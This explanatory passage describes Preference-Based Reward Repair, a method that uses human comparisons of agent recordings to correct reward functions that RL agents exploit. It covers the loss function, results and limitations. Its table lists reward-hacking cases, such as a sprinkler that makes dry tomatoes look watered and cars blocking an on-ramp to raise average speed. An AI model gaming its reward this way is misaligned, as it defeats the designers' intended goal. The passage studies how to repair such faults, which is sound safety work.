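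### Repairing a reward from preferences

A designer can also keep the reward and correct only the parts that cause bad behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) for this in October 2025. It adds a learned correction $g$ to the original reward and needs a reference policy, such as an older controller, for comparison. Each round has three steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
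2. Record the agent and the reference policy, and ask a person which recording is better in each pair.
3. Fit the correction to all the answers so far, and add it to the original reward.

Suppose the original reward gives 9 to a recording of an agent that exploits a flaw and 4 to the reference, but the person prefers the reference. Raising the reference's total by 6 would fix the order, and so would lowering the agent's by 6. PBRR favours lowering it, because raising the reference's total would encourage the next agent to copy a policy that may be mediocre. Its loss function is

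$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \, \underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}} \left[ g(A)^2 + g(B)^2 \right] + \lambda_2 \, \underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}} \left[ g(A)^2 \right],$$

where $A$ is the preferred recording in a pair, $B$ is the other one, and $g(A)$ is the total correction over $A$. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which fits the person's choices. The second discourages changes where the original reward already agreed with the person. The third applies where they disagreed, and discourages changes to the preferred recording, so most of the correction falls on the other one. The last two terms lose weight as evidence accumulates.

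The team tested PBRR on four tasks with known reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the original reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Merging traffic | average speed rises if cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | low treatment costs come before health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | lockdowns have no political cost | 6,241 |

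After two rounds, PBRR's agents did much better than those from every other method on three tasks, and matched the best alternative on the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and fitting a correction with the usual loss. PBRR's agents also eventually outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. PBRR worked about as well with a random reference policy, but it did not lead to near-optimal behaviour in the grid world when it started from a random reward. The method therefore needs an original reward that is at least partly right.

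Two rounds take 722 comparisons on each of the first two tasks and 12,482 on the pandemic task. At a minute each, these would take a person about 12 hours and 208 hours, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the answers from the true reward. Performance got worse in the grid world when they made the simulated answers much noisier, so that the chance of judging a pair correctly fell from 90% to 75%, for example. The 361 comparisons in a round on the first two tasks come from only 19 recordings of each of the two policies, so a person could supply every answer by ranking the 38 recordings.

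PBRR can also stop correcting the reward too early. Once the agent beats the reference policy and the reward ranks it higher, the comparisons show no error to correct, even if a much better policy exists.

The team also applied the first test on the list to the repaired rewards. New agents trained on fresh seeds did nearly as well as possible on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. With longer training, performance held up or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse on the insulin task.

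Humans wrote all the original rewards in the main experiments. Searched rewards may be harder to repair with PBRR, because it could reduce a useful exploration bonus as if it were an error, and that could make the task harder to learn.
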